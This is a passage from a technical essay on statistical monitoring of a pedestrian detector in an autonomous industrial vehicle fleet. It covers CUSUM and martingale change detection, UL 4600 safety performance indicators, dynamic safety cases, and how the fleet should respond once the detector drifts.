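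encounters to detection ≈ (b + e⁻ᵇ − 1) / 0.0081

encounters between false alarms ≈ (eᵇ − b − 1) / 0.0048

| Threshold b | Detection of a 1% miss rate | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250 encounters (2.5 days) | 3,300 encounters (33 days) |
| 5 | 490 encounters (5 days) | 29,600 encounters (296 days) |
| 7 | 740 encounters (7 days) | 226,000 encounters (6 years) |

The delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially, so a somewhat longer delay means far fewer false alarms. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) also proves this relationship between delay and false alarms for a variant of the test.

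These formulas assume that the sum lands exactly on the threshold. In the path above, it jumped from 3.86 to 5.47, and such overshoot makes both true run lengths longer than the formulas predict. For a threshold of 5, an exact calculation gives about 570 encounters to detection and 51,000 between false alarms. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) points out that engineers generally cannot achieve a chosen run length exactly, because the sum moves in steps.

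A larger error can come from the normal rate. The fleet's validation estimated this rate at 0.2%, with an upper bound of 0.39%. If the true rate is 0.39%, the claim still holds, but the chart gives a false alarm about every seven weeks.

A false alarm can come well before the average of 296 days. Xie and colleagues explain that the time to a false alarm is close to exponentially distributed, so the fleet has a 10% chance of one in the first month and a 71% chance within a year. If the operator cares about a fixed period, the engineers can instead set the threshold to limit the chance of a false alarm in that period, as *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) does for hospitals. To keep that chance to 5% over a year, the fleet would need a threshold of about 8.1, and detection would take almost nine days.

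If the two rates are right, a more sophisticated test than CUSUM would not help much. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a tribute to the statistician Gary Lorden, no test has the shortest delay for every time of change among tests with the same average time between false alarms. Lorden therefore judged tests by their worst-case average delay, and by that measure CUSUM is essentially the best possible.

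### How many people the fleet misses before the alarm

The engineers audit 100 encounters a day, but the fleet has 10,000. In the five days before the alarm, the fleet has 50,000 encounters, so at a miss rate of 1% the detector misses about 500 people instead of the usual 100.

A worse fault triggers the alarm sooner, but the number of people missed hardly falls. With overshoot included, a threshold of 5 gives:

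| New miss rate | Audited encounters before the alarm | Days | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,400 | 24 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 570 | 5.7 | 570 |
| 2% | 220 | 2.2 | 440 |
| 5% | 80 | 0.8 | 400 |

Three misses bring the sum to only 4.83, so an alarm requires at least four. The audit covers one encounter in 100, so on average the detector has missed 400 people by the time the auditors find four of them. No choice of statistics avoids these misses while the threshold and the sampling rate stay the same.

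The table also assumes that labels arrive immediately. *CGR-CUSUM* compares charts for failures of medical implants and finds that a yes-or-no chart lags the continuous ones by a year, because it records each outcome only after a year. If the fleet's labels take two weeks to arrive, a detector with a 1% miss rate will miss another 1,400 people in that time.

Auditing more encounters speeds up detection. With 1,000 audits a day and a threshold of 7.3, the time between false alarms would stay roughly the same, and a 1% miss rate would be detected in under a day, after about 80 misses. However, at five minutes an encounter, labelling would take 83 hours of work a day.

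The audit therefore cannot be the fleet's only protection. The laser scanner and the low speed have to protect against a run of 500 or more misses, or about 2,000 if the labels are late, in the same conditions that caused the misses. Suppose one miss in a million normally leads to a collision. Then 500 misses lead to an expected 0.0005 collisions. If mud covers the scanner as well as the camera, and one miss in 1,000 leads to a collision, the expected number is 0.5. The safety case needs evidence about the second situation, which tests of a clean scanner do not provide.

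The camera's own health monitors have to react to mud and knocks within minutes. The audit is for changes those monitors cannot detect, such as dark blue overalls. Hodge and colleagues want the immediate response to each monitor's alerts specified when the system is deployed. The response to an audit alarm has to allow for the alarm coming days after the change.

### Gradual drift and changing conditions

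A slowly ageing camera may spend weeks just above the 0.5% limit, where this chart is slowest to detect a problem. At a miss rate of 0.5%, the average score is almost zero, so the sum drifts up and down and takes an average of 24 days to reach the threshold. Engineers who want to catch smaller changes can design the chart to detect a miss rate of, say, 0.6%, but they will need more encounters.

Updating the normal rate from recent data would make matters worse. If the miss rate rose by 10% a month and the engineers reset the normal rate every month, no single monthly rise would look alarming, but after a year the miss rate would have gone from 0.2% to 0.63%. The normal rate should still be based on the validation.

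Podkopaev and Ramdas offer a test that allows the error rate to drift in any way. It calculates a lower bound on the average error since monitoring began, which remains valid however often it is checked, and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance. Because the average covers the whole monitoring period, the test can be slow to detect a late change. After eleven months at 0.2%, a jump to 1% would take more than six further months to bring the fleet's average above 0.5%. To address this, they suggest starting a new test at every time point and stopping at the first alarm from any of them. The guarantee then changes from a small chance of ever raising a false alarm to a minimum average time between false alarms.

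*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* reduces the number of true labels such a test needs. A second model produces synthetic labels for many images, and a few true labels correct their average bias. In one experiment, gradually increasing noise degraded a classifier's input images, and the test used one true label and 15 synthetic ones at each step. The alarm came about 160 steps after the average error crossed the limit, compared with 200 steps using true labels alone. A method using no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. The experiment allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a safety case, and allowing a smaller chance would lengthen the delays.

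More night driving can also set off the chart, even if the detector hasn't changed. In December, when 40% of encounters are at night, an unchanged detector would have an expected miss rate of 0.47%, and the chart would raise an alarm after about four weeks. Charts of surgeons' results have the same problem when patients are sicker. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* describes charts that score each patient against that patient's own expected risk. If the fleet's chart scored each encounter against the expected risk of a miss by day or night, and looked for a fivefold rise in the odds of a miss, a detection at night would subtract 0.039 from the chart's total and one by day only 0.004.

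The adjusted chart tests whether the detector has got worse in given conditions, and the plain one tests whether it is missing more people overall. The fleet's claim limits the overall miss rate, so the plain chart is still needed. I would run both, since the engineers can use the same labels for each.

### Correlated frames

The scores assume that each result is independent of the last, which is far from true of video frames. Suppose the engineers scored frames instead of encounters and wanted to detect a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 10%. Each missed frame would again add 1.61, so one person hidden for four frames, less than half a second at ten frames a second, would set off the alarm. Using one result per encounter avoids this, and choosing encounters at random from the whole fleet makes it unlikely that several involve the same person on the same afternoon.

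Some signals switch between good and bad phases even when nothing is wrong. Guo and Su found this in software that predicts the paths of other vehicles, whose errors rise in complicated traffic and fall afterwards. Their monitor takes pairs of successive errors in blocks of 50, measures how far each block differs from normal driving, and adds the differences to a running sum that resets at zero. It cut the detection delay by 15–35% at a similar rate of false alarms.

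### Many monitors and one bad vehicle

False-alarm rates add up across monitors. If each of the 50 vehicles has four monitors, and each monitor gives a false alarm every 296 days on average, the operator gets one every day and a half on average. Correlation between the monitors doesn't change this average, but the alarms then tend to come in bunches, for example whenever there is fog. To get back to one false alarm in about 300 days across the fleet, each CUSUM would need a threshold of about 10.3 instead of 5, which would raise its delay from 490 encounters to about 1,140.

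A single chart for the whole fleet avoids the extra alarms but can hide a bad vehicle. Suppose one camera has a fault and misses 10% of people, while the other 49 vehicles stay at 0.2%. The fleet average is

(49 × 0.2% + 10%) / 50 = 0.396%

This is within the 0.5% limit, so the claim about the fleet formally holds even though one vehicle misses 20 people a day. The fleet chart would take about 46 days to raise an alarm, and by then that vehicle would have missed about 920 people. The claim needs a second limit that applies to each vehicle.

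Separate charts for each vehicle have little data, because 100 audits a day is only two per vehicle. They work better if the engineers tune them to large faults. If the charts are tuned to catch a miss rate of 10%, each miss adds 3.91 to a chart's score and each detection subtracts 0.10, so two misses close together reach the threshold of 5. The bad vehicle's chart would raise an alarm after about 21 audited encounters, or ten days, by which time the vehicle would have missed about 200 people. The 50 charts together would give a false alarm about every three months.

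Vehicles also differ in how busy they are, so a vehicle by the canteen will collect results, and false alarms, faster than one at the edge of the site. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* stresses that hospitals similarly treat very different numbers of patients in the same period.

### A test that needs no known miss rates

To use CUSUM, engineers must specify the normal rate and the changed rate they want to detect. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) argues that they usually don't know how the data will change. A conformal test martingale assumes only that, if nothing has changed, the order of the observations carries no information.

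The method first gives each audited encounter a score for strangeness, such as how late the detector reported the person. It then works out p, the share of encounters so far that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The method bets against this with an imaginary capital of 1, which it multiplies after each encounter by

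1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, the capital grows when strange encounters become common. A p of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and 14 of these in a row would take it past 100. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy can expect to gain, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) tested this on models that predict wine quality. They trained the models on white wines and then switched to red. With the alarm threshold set at 100, the median delay for scores based on prediction errors ranged from 55 to 720 wines, depending on the model and on whether the score kept the sign of the error. In the slowest case, at least a quarter of the runs gave no alarm within 1,000 red wines.

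The capital also shrinks while nothing changes, typically to about a fiftieth of its starting value after 1,000 observations, and it has to regain that loss after a later change. Vovk and colleagues therefore also compare the capital with its lowest earlier value, which is another form of the CUSUM reset. As with the restarted tests, this removes the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm and guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms.

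With plain hits and misses, the martingale's weaker assumption makes it very slow to raise an alarm. A miss can multiply the capital by at most 1.5, and at a miss rate of 1% the random losses on detections outweigh these gains, so a full bet loses about 4% of the capital per encounter. Even with the best fixed stake, the capital would take about 480 days to reach 100. CUSUM is in effect a bet too, but it uses known odds and multiplies the capital by 5 after a miss. The fleet should use the martingale only with a graded score, such as lateness in metres.

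Detection can be fast with graded scores. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared martingales with the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas on three public datasets in which the relation between inputs and answers changed. The martingales raised the alarm after 115 to 192 observations on average, and the other test took three to five times as long, partly because it requires evidence that the error has risen, while a martingale reacts to any change in the scores.

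That sensitivity also causes unnecessary alarms. In another test by Prinster and colleagues, on medical spending, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm when the mix of people changed, even though the predictions had become more reliable than required. Their version, which reweights the old data to match the new mix, did not. On the fleet's site, the daily change from light to dark would break the assumption about order every evening. Vovk and colleagues suggest shuffling new observations in batches. Batches of one day would remove that pattern but could delay an alarm by up to a day, during which the fleet could miss another 100 people at a miss rate of 1%.

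## Feeding operating data back into the safety case

When the audit chart raises an alarm, the fleet's engineers know that the detector is probably missing more people than it used to. They still have to work out which claims in the safety case are affected, and whether those claims are now false or only less well supported. This is much easier if they decided before release which measurements are relevant to each claim and what values would count against that claim.

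### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, is an American safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL (2023) released the current version, Edition 3, on 17 March 2023 with additions for autonomous trucks. Under the standard, assessors also examine supporting services and processes, which for the fleet would include the workshop that cleans the cameras.

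The ANSI/UL 4600 standard connects measurements to claims through safety performance indicators. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024), the standard defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, and the result of comparing the two counts for or against a particular claim in the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) had proposed this definition because people were using the term for measures that had little to do with safety.

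An indicator's value has to come from measurement, so a theoretical calculation doesn't qualify. A 1% miss rate for one camera is not an indicator without a threshold, because whether 1% is good enough depends on what the other sensors catch. A measure of how smoothly a vehicle corners may have a threshold, but it belongs to passenger comfort unless a safety claim depends on it. If the value fails to meet the threshold, the indicator is violated and the claim attached to it is false. Ratiu and colleagues note that a claim can also be false when its indicator is not violated.

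Under the definition, the comparison is either true or false, but most of the fleet's measurements are samples, which vary by chance. Suppose the engineers audit 3,000 encounters in a month to test the claim that the detector misses no more than 0.5% of them. If the true miss rate were exactly 0.5%, they would expect 15 misses. The probability of seeing 8 or fewer would be below 5%, and so would the probability of seeing 23 or more.

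| Misses in 3,000 audited encounters | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | Supports it at 95% confidence |
| 9 to 22 | Leaves it undecided |
| 23 or more | Refutes it at 95% confidence |

A detector that still misses 0.2% would fall in the undecided range in about 15% of months. Koopman and Kane allow more than two values if the logic of the safety case can handle them, so "undecided" can be a valid result. The engineers should decide in advance how to respond to it. A larger audit the following month seems a reasonable minimum.

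### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions with pedestrians, while leading indicators measure events and conditions that tend to precede it. For the fleet, leading indicators include misses found in the audit, emergency stops by the laser scanner, and hours driven with a dirty lens. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 does not accept a safety case that relies on lagging indicators alone. It also recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with the harm that followed, and recalibrating those indicators.

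The fleet could not rely on collision data even if the standard allowed it. With 20 misses a day and one collision per million misses, it would average one collision about every 137 years. A year without a collision is therefore almost no evidence that the detector is within its limit.

A single event does not necessarily refute a claim about a rate. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million km. An incident may be the one that the budget allows, and only the history of the whole fleet can show whether there are too many. But the timing of the event also matters. If the site's budget were one contact with a pedestrian in ten years, the chance of a contact within the first three months would be only 2.5%, so an engineer would need a good argument for treating such a contact as the one the budget allows.

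### Asking what would refute each claim

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) use the safety case to decide what to monitor, rather than monitoring whatever the system already records, as engineers tend to do. For each element of the safety case, including the evidence and assumptions, they ask what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat it. They write each answer as a challenge claim, such as "changes have been made to the vehicle after deployment", and name the counter-evidence that would show it to be true. For each piece of counter-evidence, they specify what to monitor, how to judge it, and what value triggers a response.

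Their example is an object detector on a self-driving car. One trigger is a camera not calibrated for more than six months, and another is a vehicle running an unapproved software version. Some of the monitors are paperwork, such as change reports, which no sensor on the vehicle could replace.

The fleet's list of assumptions A1 to A8 already has a defeater for each, which covers part of this work. Going through the rest of the argument in the same way turns up claims that nobody had thought of monitoring:

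| Element of the safety case | What would refute it | Measurement | Violated when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 0.5% of encounters in any month | The audit finds too many misses | Misses in 3,000 audited encounters | 23 or more |
| A7: no more encounters in the dark than in validation | The nights grow longer | Share of the month's encounters in the dark | Over 10% |
| The laser scanner stops the vehicle when the detector misses someone | The vehicle doesn't stop | Weekly test with a dummy and the detector switched off | Any failure |
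| The audit labels are correct | A second labeller finds people whom the first overlooked | Share overlooked in recordings labelled twice | Over 5% |
| Contacts with pedestrians stay within the budget | Too many contacts | Contacts since release | More than the budget makes plausible |

The row about labels is easy to forget, yet the result in the first row depends on it.

Thresholds need the same statistical care as alarms. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy set one trigger at a rate of missed pedestrians 10% above the rate in testing. This was still within the safety requirement, so engineers would learn of a problem before the requirement was broken. For the fleet, whose tested rate is 0.20%, the same trigger would be 0.22%. In a month's 3,000 audited encounters, that raises the expected number of misses from 6 to 6.6. The trigger would therefore be 7 misses, which an unchanged detector would reach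 in about 39% of months. Telling 0.22% from 0.20% reliably would take roughly 570,000 audited encounters, or over 15 years at 100 a day. An early warning is still worth having, but at this rate of auditing it is practical only for larger changes.

Between audits, the fleet has to use substitutes for the miss rate. Schubert and colleagues suggest the spread of outputs across several models, the weather, the time of day and the vehicle's speed. Limits on these can be violated within seconds, but each substitute needs a further argument that it tracks the miss rate.

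A violated trigger leads to an impact assessment. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy write that an excess of missed pedestrians could mean that the tests were poor, the environment has changed, another subsystem is underperforming, or the trigger was badly chosen. The problem may affect the whole fleet or only the vehicles in one region. The engineers then either act or add a rebuttal to the safety case, for example that other means of detecting pedestrians keep the risk tolerable. One sample rebuttal from Hawkins and Ryan Conmy is that the trigger came from unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur. Reviewers should be wary of this rebuttal because engineers could offer it after almost any incident.

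### Monitoring the indicators themselves

A set of indicators supports the claim that someone will notice if the safety case stops being valid. Ratiu and colleagues, who work at or with Volkswagen group companies, divide the argument for this claim into three parts: engineers have defined enough indicators and keep them up to date; they collect and analyse violations in time; and they respond adequately, by changing the safety case, the way the fleet operates or the system itself.

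The researchers then attack their own argument with 11 challenge claims. One is that no set of indicators can be sufficient for a complex system in an open world. Others are that violations may arrive too late for anybody to respond, or that nobody may find the cause. To detect such failures they propose eight "meta-SPIs", which are indicators about the indicators. Four of them translate easily to the fleet:

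| What the meta-indicator detects | Example on the site | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A loss with no earlier violation lower down | A vehicle hits someone after a year of clean audits | The set of indicators has a gap |
| A new violation before the analysis of the last one is complete | A second dirty-lens violation arrives while the first is still under investigation | The safety team is overloaded |
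| A violation with no conclusive cause | Misses rise and the recordings don't show why | The vehicles record too little |
| The same violation after a response | Misses stay high after the workshop has realigned the cameras | The response didn't work |

The overload indicator is perhaps the most useful of these, because it doesn't depend on an accident occurring and takes no effort to measure. The first would almost never be violated, however bad the indicators were, because only one collision is expected in 137 years. A related meta-indicator compares higher and lower levels of the argument without waiting for a loss. If the scanner's emergency stops for pedestrians double while the audited miss rate stays flat, either the audit overlooks some misses or something other than the detector has changed.

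Ratiu and colleagues challenge only the claims they consider more uncertain, but not the claim that the mechanism for collecting violations is dependable. That looks optimistic, because gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reported crashes, and an indicator computed from such data would make the system look safer than it is. The fleet should have a meta-indicator for missing data, such as vehicles whose recordings did not arrive. Ratiu and colleagues call the pattern initial work and had not yet tried the meta-indicators on a real fleet.

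### Dynamic safety cases and practical drift

Engineers have traditionally written a safety case to get a system approved and then left it unchanged. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the reasoning behind this practice, which is that an argument that has to change after the system enters service was invalid to begin with. That is correct for a fault that was there from the start, such as the detector's failure to recognise crouching people, but not for drift, where the argument may have been valid when it was written.

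*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed a safety case that engineers keep revising throughout a system's life. It tied monitoring to changes in the argument, with steps for identifying sources of uncertainty, analysing operating data and updating the confidence in each claim. Ratiu and colleagues object that such early work did not explain how to define the monitors or how to link a violation to a claim.

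*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) addresses a different gap, that an indicator can show which claim has failed without showing how much more dangerous the system has become. The paper therefore attaches indicators to a model of how accidents happen as well as to the written argument. The model runs from initiating events, through the barriers that should stop them, to an accident. Every event has a probability and every barrier has an integrity, the probability that it works when needed, so new data about one barrier change the estimated probability of the accident.

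They want this mainly to detect practical drift, in which people gradually relax safety margins for sensible operational reasons. Because nothing bad happens, the system appears safe while its risk rises. Denney and Pai compare it to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit. They use the term only for changes inside the system, not for changes in its surroundings, such as new clothing worn on a site.

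On the fleet's site, practical drift might begin when dispatchers let vehicles finish a delivery after a dirty-lens warning. Later, the workshop might start cleaning the laser scanners weekly instead of daily. If misses double from 20 to 40 a day, and the chance that a miss leads to a collision rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, the risk is 20 times what it was. The site still has an 86% chance of a year without a collision, and each month without one makes the new habits look more reasonable.

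### A worked example from aircraft taxiing

Denney and Pai illustrate their method with an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to steer itself along a runway's centreline. The accident to prevent is running off the side of the runway. One barrier, which they call perception failover, disengages the learned perception when it can't be trusted, for example because the runway markings are obscured. Another is emergency braking. All the numbers are illustrative and apply to taxiing at dusk, in low visibility, on a wet runway.

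Before release, the failover works in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated integrity is 24/32, or 0.75. After release, the operator wants aircraft to clear the runway sooner and lets them stray further from the centreline before the failover acts. In the next 10 operations the failover breaks its original requirement 4 times. Denney and Pai insist on counting against the original requirement, because a count against the relaxed one would hide the change. Adding the new results to the old gives

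(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 0.714

They also raise the estimated probability of obscured markings from 10/200 (5%) to 14/210 (6.7%). The operator then relaxes the emergency braking too, and its integrity falls to about 0.96.

| Stage | Failover integrity | Probability of running off the runway | Relative to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 0.750 | 1.6 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Failover acts later | 0.714 | 2.4 in 100,000 | 1.49 |
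| Braking also acts later | 0.714 | 24 in 100,000 | about 15 |

After the first change, the risk stays in the same broad category of the risk matrix, so a reviewer who looked only at categories would miss the rise shown by the ratio of 1.49. After the second change, the risk exceeds the approved target, though there may not have been an accident. At a risk of 24 in 100,000 per operation, there is a 79% chance that 1,000 operations would all end safely.

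The example shows how two modest relaxations can multiply, but it contains too little data to establish that anything has changed. If the failover still worked 75% of the time, there would be about a 22% chance of at least 4 failures in 10 operations. Denney and Pai set the indicator for this barrier at no more than 2 failures in 10 operations, and an unchanged barrier would exceed that limit 47% of the time.

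The count of successes is doubtful as well. The calculation counts the six other operations as successes for the failover, but it assumes that the markings were obscured in only four of the 10. If the failover was not needed in the other six, it failed every time it was needed, and the estimate should be 24/36, or 0.667. Denney and Pai warn that the binomial model may suit the data only at first, and that their software passes on single estimates without the uncertainty around them. That uncertainty is large with only 10 new observations.

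### Updating belief in a traffic-cone detector

Another way to update a safety case is to attach a number to each claim and change it as indicator results arrive. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, do this for a detector of traffic cones at motorway roadworks. They use subjective logic, the form of probability that CUBICS applied to separate driving situations. Each claim gets a belief that it is true and a disbelief, and whatever they leave short of 1 is the uncertainty. With r results in favour and s against,

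belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. In operation, software checks frames in windows of ten. A frame violates the indicator if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. For example, two of the ten frames in a window might be violations.

The first step, cumulative fusion, combines the two sets of results. When both use the same formulas, this amounts to adding the counts.

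| | In favour | Against | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 2,334 | 106 | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Window of ten frames | 8 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Both, after fusion | 2,342 | 108 | 0.955 | 0.044 | 0.001 |

Belief in the claim has hardly changed. Even if all ten frames had been violations, it would have fallen only to 0.952, because ten results count for little against 2,440. This is correct as an estimate of a fixed error rate, and ordinary Bayesian updating would give the same result. But it is useless as a warning, because belief in the claim would stay high for minutes after the detector stopped detecting anything.

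Herd, Heinemann and colleagues respond by adding uncertainty to the test result before operation starts, to allow for doubts about the test data. Raising the uncertainty to 0.1, for instance, would give the 2,440 test results the weight of only 18, and the same window would lower belief from 0.86 to 0.84. They also penalise violations immediately, because they regard a violation as a safety signal that calls for prompt action and a clean window as only weak evidence that builds up slowly.

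The penalty uses an operation from Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*, which worked out how a defeater should change such numbers. It moves part of the belief over to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from the window, and leaves uncertainty alone. The 2026 paper describes it in words without the formula. On the simplest reading, the window's disbelief of 0.167 removes a sixth of the belief:

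0.955 × (1 − 0.167) = 0.796

Disbelief rises to 0.203, so two bad frames would now trigger a rule such as "send an engineer if belief falls below 0.9".

### What the updated number means

The method behaved as its designers intended in simulated driving scenes. When cones hid one another and the detector missed several, belief dropped at once and recovered slowly. Belief rose during a stretch without violations, and much of the uncertainty remained in a short night scene. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues did not measure how often a threshold on belief would catch a real decline or give a false alarm.

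The penalty also means that 0.796 is no longer an estimate of the proportion of cones the detector finds. In terms of counts, moving a sixth of the belief to disbelief is like relabelling 390 past successes as failures. Under the same simple reading, recovering the loss would take about 8,700 clean frames, or nearly 15 minutes at ten frames a second. That may still be a sensible degree of caution.

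The penalty's effect becomes severe over a longer run. Suppose one frame in 100 is a violation, spread evenly, so that every tenth window contains one. Fusion alone would settle at a belief of about 0.99. With the penalty, belief would fall to about 0.09 after 10,000 frames, which is less than 17 minutes of driving. Each violation removes a fixed share of the belief, while each clean window adds less as the total count grows. Anyone who used the method for months would have to discount old evidence so that new results kept some weight. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues mention discounting only as a remedy for stale evidence, and leave the details to later work.

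The published procedure's definition of success causes the opposite problem, because belief can rise when it should not. A frame with no cones counts in favour of the claim, so 1,000 frames of empty motorway would raise belief from 0.956 to 0.969 although the detector had found nothing. Belief would also rise if the detector missed two out of five cones in every frame, because missing fewer than half the cones in a frame does not violate the indicator. The test results count cones and the windows count frames, so adding them together mixes two different error rates. These problems can be fixed, for example by leaving out empty frames and giving the frame-level indicator its own claim.

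The method's assumption that windows are independent is harder to fix. A cone hidden behind another stays hidden from one window to the next, so a single difficult scene can cause several penalties in a row. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues plan to model this dependence.

The biggest obstacle for the fleet is obtaining ground truth. The simulator supplied the position of every cone, so software could count the misses in each frame. On the site, that information comes from an audit of 100 encounters a day, and the results may arrive two weeks late. The engineers could run the update on audit results, but the "immediate" update could then be two weeks late. They could instead use a substitute, such as disagreement with the laser scanner, but belief in the claim would then depend on how well the substitute identifies misses.

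### Automatic updating or expert review

People who know the system can meet every few months, or after a violation, to read the evidence and decide whether each claim still stands, instead of relying on a continuously updated number.

Updating a safety case automatically is faster and more consistent than doing it by hand. Chen and colleagues describe manual upkeep as slow and prone to inconsistency when a system changes quickly, and a committee would struggle to keep up with a fleet that has monthly software releases. People are also inclined to find reasons why their system is still safe. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept that an assurance case requires human judgement but call that judgement fallible and prone to confirmation bias. A formula applies the same penalty whether or not a delivery contract depends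 on the result. It can also raise confidence in a claim after a long clean record, whereas an indicator in a purely verbal argument can only refute the claim or leave it unchanged.

The case for expert review is that the formula leaves out why failures happen. Missed pedestrians may be due to mud, a new contractor or a careless labeller, and a count cannot distinguish these causes, which have quite different consequences for the rest of the safety case. People can also give numbers more weight than they deserve. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that confidence scores can be manipulated to create an illusion of rigour, and recommends recording the reasons for dismissing a defeater so that others can check them. A score could easily be inflated without bad intent, as when someone decides to count empty frames as successes for the cone detector.

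Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, lists subjectivity, false precision and difficulty of interpretation among the weaknesses of numerical methods, and finds that little is known about whether practitioners use them. Diemert's method, Certus, lets engineers state beliefs in words, such as "very high belief", and make them depend on the value of an indicator. A program then works out the resulting belief in the top claim. Engineers therefore don't have to give a figure such as 0.796 when they can't justify the third digit, although two engineers may still mean different things by "very high". Diemert tested Certus with a series of analyses and one case study.

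The two approaches suit different decisions. Counting should settle beyond dispute whether the audit found 23 misses, but people need to look at the recordings to work out what those misses have in common. Even Herd, Heinemann and colleagues expect fleet operators to watch the numbers continuously while regulators read periodic summaries, and they suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a minimum period. This avoids constant switching back and forth, but with a pedestrian detector the delay means more missed people, and the engineers should calculate how many before they choose the minimum period.

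The safest arrangement for the fleet is probably to withdraw claims automatically, based on the indicators, but let only people restore them. If the March audit finds 23 misses, the claim for 2027 lapses that day, without a meeting. The engineers then meet to find the cause and decide what evidence would justify reinstating the claim, and they record their reasons. A manager who wants to treat March as an exception must say so in writing and get the agreement of somebody outside the project.

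## Restricting, repairing or retraining the sensor after drift

When the claim for 2027 lapses, 50 vehicles are still driving around the site. The engineers need one response for the next few seconds and others for the coming night and the rest of the year. They have to prepare most of these before release, because a response such as an emergency stop must be tested before it is needed.

| Response | Time it takes | What the safety case must already show |
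|---|---|---|
| Slow down or stop | Seconds | The vehicle stops in time on wet ground with a full load, and the place where it stops is safe |
| Fall back on another sensor | Seconds | That sensor is good enough alone at the reduced speed, and the switch to it works |
| Withdraw the fleet | Minutes to hours | Somebody has the authority and a tested way to do it |
| Bar a condition or place | Hours | The vehicle can recognise the condition, and the limit on misses holds in the remaining ones |
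| Clean, realign or replace the camera | Hours to days | A workshop test can tell whether the camera is back in its validated state |
| Change the model | Weeks to months | The organisation can retrain, test, install and, if necessary, remove a release |

### Slowing, stopping and falling back

Bloomfield and colleagues list four recovery actions that a monitor might trigger: a brief course correction, degraded operation such as a lower speed, a temporary halt, and an abort, in which the vehicle returns to its starting point or shuts down. They assume that all four actions, like the monitors, use conventional software.

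A lower speed helps more than one might expect. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

s = v · t + v² / (2a)

Suppose the fleet's laser scanner reliably detects a person at 5 metres, the emergency stop has a 0.3-second delay, and wet concrete allows a deceleration of 2.5 m/s². The vehicle needs 4.7 metres to stop from 15 km/h, but only 1.7 metres from 8 km/h. Slowing to 8 km/h therefore increases the spare distance from 0.3 to 3.3 metres, which leaves room for worn tyres or a person walking towards the vehicle. The deceleration is the weakest of these assumptions, so the engineers should measure it with the heaviest load before release.

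Stopping is not always the safest response. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to define and verify a "minimum risk strategy" for operation outside the envelope. For instance, a drone blown out to sea should not land, and a submersible that has sunk too deep should rise. On the industrial site, a vehicle that stops across the fire station's exit creates a new hazard, so its map needs to mark places that it must slowly drive out of before stopping.

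The lidar fallback in the Connected Dependability Cage detects vehicles as rectangles and pedestrians as cylinders. The researchers' test included a person lying on the road, who may not fit a cylinder. Such a fallback should therefore brake for any object in the vehicle's path, whatever its class. Aslam and colleagues also describe a remote control centre, where an operator can change a vehicle's driving mode, stop it, steer it or send help. The vehicle takes back control only after the operator confirms that the problem is over.

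A remote operator is too slow to be the first response. Hawkins and colleagues mention a finding that drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise an automated car's steering after taking over. In that time, a site vehicle at 15 km/h travels about 146 metres. The vehicle should therefore stop before calling the operator. Operators who seldom take over also get out of practice, and one who misreads the situation may override a vehicle that was behaving safely.

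### Restricting the fleet at night

In March 2027 the fleet's audit chart raises an alarm. Under a rule agreed before release, every vehicle immediately drops to 8 km/h. The full audit for the month finds 23 misses in 3,000 encounters, which refutes the claim, and the engineers split the results by light:

| Condition | Audited encounters | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2,700 | 4 | 0.15% |
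| Night | 300 | 19 | 6.3% |

The recordings show that most of the people missed at night were wearing dark blue. A contractor's night crew had started work without anyone telling the engineers, so assumption A4, that people on site look like the people in the validation data, no longer held. Orange vests would be the cheapest remedy, but the crew are welders and the site's vests are not flame-resistant.

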